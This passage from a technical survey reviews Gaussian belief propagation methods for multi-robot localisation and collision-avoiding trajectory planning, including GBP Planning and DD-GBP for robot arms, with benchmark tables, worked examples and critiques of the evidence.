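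Each robot stores the variables for its own positions, the factors for its own movements, and the factors for its own sightings of other robots. The robot that made a sighting keeps the factor because only that robot needs to know how its sensor works. If robot A sees robot B, the exchange goes as follows:

1. A creates a factor and publishes an empty message addressed to B's position at that time.
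2. B reads it and publishes its current estimate of that position.
3. A uses the estimate to linearise the factor, and publishes a proper message.
4. B uses the message to improve its estimate, and both continue to update.

Robots can read each other's messages at any time and in any order, without knowing how many robots there are. The design assumes that all robots have synchronised clocks for time-stamping their measurements.

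Murai and colleagues compared GBP with a central solver in a simulated arena 100 metres across. In this test every robot could communicate with every other, and GBP ran for 20 rounds per movement. The table gives the average position error in metres:

| Robots | Sensor range | Central solver | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 m | 0.660 | 0.770 |
| 64 | 10 m | 0.154 | 0.290 |
| 128 | 10 m | 0.060 | 0.105 |
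| 128 | 30 m | 0.006 | 0.006 |

GBP was as accurate as the central solver when robots saw many others, but with short-range sensors its error was up to almost twice as large. Murai and colleagues explain that GBP quickly corrects errors between neighbours but needs many more rounds to correct slow drift across the whole team. The distant charger example in the section on reactive message passing shows the same weakness.

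They also varied the number of rounds per movement from 10 to 50. The estimates were already useful at 10 rounds, and additional rounds improved them by smaller and smaller amounts. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that the algorithm can be interrupted, although it comes from localisation, not planning.

In other simulations, each robot contacted only one other per round. The average error kept falling as the team grew from 32 to 1,024 robots. With 50 robots, the error stayed low when half the messages were lost, and also when up to 80% of the sightings were nonsense, because the system automatically gives less weight to a factor that conflicts strongly with the rest of the graph. Poor starting estimates were a bigger problem, and errors grew sharply once those estimates were off by about half a metre and half a radian. The system also ran on nine real robots, using only their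 onboard computers.

Others have since used GBP for related estimation problems. *A Distributed Gaussian Process Model for Multi-Robot Mapping* (2026) applies it to mapping, and in *Gaussian Processes for Modelling Spatial Fields with Robot Swarms* (2026), a swarm uses it to agree on a common frame of reference without global positioning.

### GBP Planning

Patwardhan, Murai and Davison (2022), in *Distributing Collaborative Multi-Robot Planning with Gaussian Belief Propagation*, combined GPMP2's trajectories with Robot Web's way of dividing the graph. In their planner, called GBP Planning, each robot on a plane plans a series of future positions and velocities up to a horizon. The states are close together in the near future and further apart later on. There are four kinds of factor:

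| Factor | What it joins | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | The current state, and the state at the horizon | Any departure from a fixed value |
| Dynamics | Neighbouring states of one robot | Acceleration |
| Obstacle | One state | Being within one robot radius of an obstacle |
| Inter-robot | Two robots' states at the same time step | Being closer than a critical distance |

The pose factors are so strong that they effectively fix both ends of the plan. The critical distance is the sum of the two robots' radii plus a small safety margin. The precision of inter-robot factors is proportional to 1/t², so they weaken further into the future and collisions in the next second matter most.

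When two robots come within radio range, each creates an inter-robot factor linking its state to the other's for every planned step except the first and last. Each linked pair of states therefore has two factors, one stored by each robot. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this arrangement as shared responsibility for safety, but also as redundant. The robots delete these factors when they move out of range.

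### One message between two robots

Suppose two robots have a radius of 2 metres and a safety margin of 1 metre, so their critical distance is 5 metres. One second from now, robot A plans to be at sideways position a = 2 and robot B at b = −2, which is only 4 metres apart. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only one of the two factors between them. The penalty is

```
h = 1 − (a − b) / 5
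```

At one second, the paper's settings give this factor a precision of 40,000. The slope of h is −1/5 with respect to a and 1/5 with respect to b, so the factor acts as a Gaussian on the distance a − b, with mean 5 and precision 40,000 / 25 = 1,600.

Suppose each robot's other factors give its position a precision of 400. The message to A then has mean −2 + 5 = 3. Its variance is 1/1,600 + 1/400, which makes its precision 320. A combines this with its own preference for 2:

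```
(400 × 2 + 320 × 3) / (400 + 320) = 2.44
```

By symmetry, B moves to −2.44, so the robots are now 4.89 metres apart. They have used 0.11 metres of the safety margin and are still 0.89 metres from touching. Because the constraint is soft, a larger precision would bring the distance closer to 5 metres but never exactly to it, so safety depends on the margin and the weights.

In two dimensions, h depends on the straight-line distance between the robots, and the planner has to linearise it again as they move. Its gradient always points along the line between them, so if they approach each other exactly head-on, the message can change their speeds but cannot move them aside. Any sideways movement has to come from other factors or small differences in position.

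### Internal and inter-robot rounds

Every 0.1 seconds, each robot in GBP Planning goes through these steps:

1. Move the current state and, if the horizon moves with the robot, the horizon state forward in time.
2. Create factors with robots that have come within range, and delete those with robots that have left.
3. Run 50 rounds of message passing among its own states, dynamics factors, pose factors and obstacle factors.
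4. Run 10 rounds with its neighbours through the inter-robot factors.

The internal rounds need no radio communication, so a robot can run as many as its processor allows. The robots negotiate during the inter-robot rounds. Patwardhan and colleagues limit these rounds because they expect communication to be the bottleneck.

### Crossing a circle and a junction

They compared the planner with Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a widely used distributed method. In ORCA, each robot uses its neighbours' current positions and velocities to choose a safe velocity, but the robots do not exchange plans.

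In the first simulation, up to 30 robots started on a circle 100 metres across at 15 metres per second and crossed to the opposite side. With GBP Planning, the robots travelled little more than the 100-metre minimum, and their least smooth trajectory was generally smoother than ORCA's smoothest. ORCA finished sooner than GBP Planning with few robots but later with many. With five obstacles in the middle, some ORCA robots got stuck in the tests with 25 and 30 robots, while all the GBP robots reached their goals.

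Increasing the radio range from 20 to 80 metres raised the time for all 30 robots to finish from 12.0 to 14.8 seconds, because robots took more neighbours into account. The length of their paths hardly changed. This suggests that robots need to exchange messages only with those nearby, which is encouraging for large teams.

In the second simulation, two streams of robots moving at 15 metres per second crossed at a junction of channels 16 metres wide. GBP Planning handled up to 5.5 robots per second without collisions or wrong exits, while ORCA began to fail at 2.3. The GBP robots adjusted their paths before they met, whereas the ORCA robots blocked the junction and pushed each other off course.

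These results show a large benefit from sharing plans, but they are weaker evidence for message passing in particular, because robots using ORCA do not share plans. Patwardhan and colleagues discuss a distributed form of model predictive control in which robots do exchange planned trajectories, but did not compare against it. They also assume that robots know exactly where they are and follow their plans perfectly, and they report no computing times.

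### When messages go missing

For the most useful test, they ran the circle experiment with 21 robots and blocked part of the communication. At every time step, each robot received nothing from a randomly chosen share of its neighbours. The numbers are averages of five runs:

| Neighbours not heard | Time at 10 m/s | Collisions | Time at 15 m/s | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5 s | 0 | 14.9 s | 0 |
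| 50% | 35.6 s | 0 | 30.6 s | 0 |
| 60% | 42.0 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0.2 |
| 80% | 87.4 s | 0 | 63.4 s | 0.8 |
| 90% | 146.9 s | 1.6 | 12.6 s | 4.6 |

At the lower speed, the robots had no collisions up to 80% loss but took more than four times as long. At the higher speed, collisions began at 60%. The 12.6 seconds in the last row is shorter than the time with perfect communication. It may be a misprint, or the robots may have driven almost straight through each other.

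The program drew a new set of blocked neighbours at every step, so even at 80% loss a robot received a message from each neighbour about once every half second. In that time, a robot moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres, roughly its own diameter. None of the runs included a radio that went silent for five seconds, which would be much more dangerous, or a robot that switched off completely and became an obstacle that sends no messages.

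### Deciding where to go

GBP Planning takes each robot's goal as an input. *A Distributed Multi-Robot Framework for Exploration, Information Acquisition and Consensus* (Patwardhan and Davison, 2023) adds two layers to the graph so that a team can choose its own goals while exploring.

The bottom layer is each robot's map, with a variable for every cell of the area. Factors between robots pull their maps towards agreement. The middle layer holds the robot's current goal. One factor draws this goal towards the cell with the best signal so far, another towards the nearest unvisited cell, and a third keeps it away from other robots' goals. The top layer plans the path, as before.

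Twenty robots that started at random places in a 200-metre square took 232 seconds to cover it with a radio range of 20 metres, and 48 seconds with a range of 100 metres. Their maps had an error of about 0.04, compared with 0.1 for each single measurement. The team also searched for a target region faster than a team using a form of particle swarm optimisation, in which robots move partly at random and partly towards the best places found so far.

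These robots explore by message passing, but unlike the information-seeking planners in the last section, they don't estimate how much they would learn from visiting a cell. Each robot follows a rule of going to the nearest unvisited cell, which it finds by an ordinary search for a minimum, outside the Gaussian inference. A rule like this works well when every unvisited cell is equally informative, but it would not lead a robot to check a sign before choosing a corridor.

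### Other planners, 2023–2026

Several other groups have used GBP for planning. *Multi-Agent Path Planning in Complex Environments using Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2025) combines it with a global path finder, which is sensible because a planner with a short horizon can steer a robot into a dead end. *DANCeRS* (2025) uses GBP to let robots in a swarm reach a consensus.

Jin and colleagues list three robot-arm methods that preceded their DD-GBP (October 2026): a 2023 planner for a single arm, a 2025 method that coordinates learned movements of two arms, and Syn-GBP, their own planner for two arms that assemble parts together. DD-GBP is the most extensively tested of the four.

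### DD-GBP: planning for robot arms

Arms are harder to plan for than robots that move on a flat surface. Each arm in these experiments has seven joints, so its state consists of 14 numbers, and a small turn of one joint can move the whole arm into a neighbouring arm's space.

DD-GBP uses much the same factors as GBP Planning, with additional ones for the limits on joint angles and speeds. The main difference is the order of the messages. Each arm keeps copies of its neighbours' planned states and treats them as fixed while it updates its own trajectory. This makes its part of the graph a tree, so one sweep from goal to start and then another from start to goal solve the linearised problem exactly. The arm sends its new trajectory to its neighbours, linearises again using whatever it has received from them, and repeats. It stops when its cost changes by less than 0.001 or after 20 iterations.

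Arms do not wait for each other and may use different time steps. To estimate where a neighbour will be at a given time, an arm interpolates between the neighbour's support states.

An arm starts a new round of planning only if it gets a new target, predicts an imminent collision, or detects a new neighbour. The program then builds a group by searching outward from that arm, linking arms within 0.4 metres of each other up to a limit, and only the arms in this group replan. If two groups overlap, a shared arm joins the group whose starting arm has the lower number. This keeps the amount of work independent of the team's size, but it needs more coordination than plain message passing between neighbours.

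### How far an interrupted plan can be from the best one

Jin and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains when planning stops early. For a given linearisation, the best trajectory solves a set of linear equations, HX = g. Let r = HX − g be the amount by which the current trajectory X fails to satisfy them. Then

```
distance from X to the best trajectory  ≤  ( ‖r‖ + δ ) / m
```

where m is a lower bound on how steeply the cost curves upwards in any direction, and δ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes in the slope of the cost. Unlike the argument that every message reduces free energy, this gives the planner a number it can compute.

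The bound can be very loose. In the example with two robots on a line,

```
H = ⎡  2000  −1600 ⎤        m = 400
    ⎣ −1600   2000 ⎦
```

and δ is zero. If planning stops at the original positions, 2 and −2, the bound is 5.7 metres. The true distance to the best solution, over both robots together, is 0.63 metres. The bound is nine times too large because the cost curves nine times more steeply when the robots move apart than when they move in the same direction.

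The proof also assumes that the graph does not change during the calculation, and that the cost curves upwards throughout a region containing both the current trajectory and the best one. No such region can contain both a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right. The bound therefore applies only to the distance from the best trajectory nearby, and a better one may exist elsewhere. No single arm can compute r from its own data, because r combines the errors of all the arms.

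DD-GBP does not use the bound to decide when to stop. The experiments do not compare the bound with actual errors or show how often the arms would succeed if planning stopped after one, five or ten iterations.

### Four arms among moving obstacles

The main benchmark has 50 simulated scenes, each with four arms standing in a square, 0.8 metres apart, and four balls moving among them at 0.2 metres per second. Every arm has 60 seconds to visit three targets without touching anything. Jin and colleagues adapted six other methods to the task. Several of these use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the trajectory and carries out its first part. The last column gives the time to update an existing plan.

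| Method | Approach | Success | Targets reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-GBP | GBP on local trees | 92.5% | 3.00 | 16 ms |
| Syn-GBP | GBP in synchronised rounds | 53.5% | 2.99 | 8 ms |
| GPMP2 | One central least-squares problem | 23.0% | 2.93 | 15 ms |
| Gafur | MPC with deadlock avoidance | 19.5% | 2.05 | 88 ms |
| MR-STORM | Random sampling on a graphics card | 9.5% | 2.95 | 24 ms |
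| DMPC | Distributed MPC | 2.0% | 2.24 | 229 ms |
| NADMM | MPC with negotiated agreement | 0.0% | 1.05 | 559 ms |

The success rates are per arm, not per scene. Of the 200 arms, 14 hit a ball and one could not reach its last target because neighbouring arms blocked it. No two arms collided. Depending on how the 15 failures were distributed across scenes, all four arms succeeded in 70% to 92% of scenes.

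The lead over the other methods is large, but the comparison with GPMP2 is not entirely fair. The original GPMP2 checks for collisions between support states, and the version in this benchmark does not. When Jin and colleagues removed these checks from DD-GBP, its success rate fell to 64.0%. They also tested other changes:

| Version of DD-GBP | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With predicted obstacle movements | 98.0% | 17 ms |
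| Standard | 92.5% | 16 ms |
| Without the tree-based message order | 90.0% | 21 ms |
| Replanning all the time | 89.0% | 13 ms |
| All four arms always connected | 83.5% | 24 ms |
| Fixed time step | 77.5% | 14 ms |
| No checks between support states | 64.0% | 7 ms |

Message order saved time, but it made a difference of only five arms in 200, which could easily be chance. The checks between support states and the adjustable time step mattered much more, and a central planner could use both. The benchmark therefore shows that GBP is fast enough for this task, but not that it finds better trajectories than a central solver with the same factors.

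### Lost packets and fast obstacles

Lost messages hardly affected DD-GBP's success rate, which was 90.5% with 10% of packets lost, 84.5% with 50% and 86.0% with 90%. The rate was between 85.0% and 89.0% when robots used neighbours' plans that were up to five updates old.

One explanation is that the arms' plans change slowly, so old information is still useful. Another is that communication between arms was not the main difficulty in these scenes. Almost all the failures were collisions with balls, whose positions each arm gets without messages from its neighbours. A run with every packet lost would help distinguish between these explanations, but the tests stop at 90% packet loss.

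The speed of the balls mattered far more. At 0.1 metres per second, 96.0% of the arms succeeded, compared with 55.0% at 0.3 and 26.5% at 0.4. The standard version assumes that each ball will stay where it is. Predicting the balls' movements raised success from 92.5% to 98.0% at 0.2 metres per second, so better forecasts might also help at higher speeds. Errors of 5 centimetres in the measured positions of the balls reduced success to 77.5%.

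### Thirty simulated arms and two real ones

To test scaling, Jin and colleagues removed the balls and placed up to 30 arms one metre apart in a grid. The average time to update a plan rose from under 5 milliseconds for one arm to 15.8 milliseconds for 30, and 99.87% of the arms in the largest team succeeded. Syn-GBP was faster, at 7.5 milliseconds, but only 94.2% of its arms succeeded.

This is the best evidence so far that planning by message passing scales with the number of robots. The time increased only about 40% from four arms to 30, since each arm interacts only with those close to it. It would probably grow faster in a more crowded layout, where every arm could reach many others. All the simulated arms ran on a single workstation, so the measured times don't include the delays of a real network.

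Two real arms then moved objects across a shared table while a person held obstacles in their way. A camera located the obstacles 30 times a second. The arms stayed at least 10.7 centimetres from each other and came within 3.2 centimetres of an obstacle without touching it. The demonstration shows that the method works on real hardware, but it gives no success rate.

### Passing left or passing right

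All these planners represent a trajectory by a single Gaussian. Because a Gaussian has only one peak, it cannot represent both ways around an obstacle, which would take two peaks, one for each side.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards the centre of a round obstacle. Let z be its sideways offset from the centre, in metres, when it passes. The penalty is z² for leaving the straight line, plus 9(1 − |z|)² for coming within one metre of the centre. The total is lowest at z = 0.9 and z = −0.9, so passing on either side is equally good.

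If the planner starts with a trajectory slightly to the right, GBP gives a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.22. This belief does not show that the left side is just as good. A Gaussian fitted to both routes would be worse, because its mean would be zero. The trajectory at zero goes through the middle of the obstacle and is about 3,300 times less probable than either route.

If the obstacle moves 0.3 metres to the right, passing on the left has a cost of 0.44 and passing on the right has a cost of 1.52. A planner that starts from its previous trajectory will still pass on the right, because every small change to that trajectory raises the cost. Planners usually avoid such local minima by trying several starting trajectories or using a separate route finder, both of which add a step outside the message passing.

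Every pair of robots that meet must choose which side to pass on. Ten robots that all cross each other's paths have 45 pairs, and up to 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) combinations of sides. GBP settles into one of them, depending on where the robots start. In the circle experiment, the paths were still smooth and short, probably because many combinations are almost equally good in open space. In a narrow corridor, one wrong choice could block everyone. Max-sum and similar methods can compare discrete options, but none of the planners in this section combines them with GBP.

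### A likely trajectory is not a policy

In the terms of the 2024 framework, these planners do MAP inference. This is enough when a robot can control its movements precisely, although the planner can still get stuck in a local minimum. The "noise" in the motion factors represents the robot's own acceleration, not chance events that the planner could optimistically assume will turn out well. If the model included real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, the planner would make that assumption about them.

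The planners also don't account for what they will see later. Suppose a person stands in a robot's way and is about to step left or right, with equal probability. A good policy is to slow down, wait until the person moves, and then pass on the other side. A Gaussian forecast puts the person in the middle, where they will not be, and the robot plans a single path around that point at normal speed. It will replan when the person moves, but by then it may be too close to stop.
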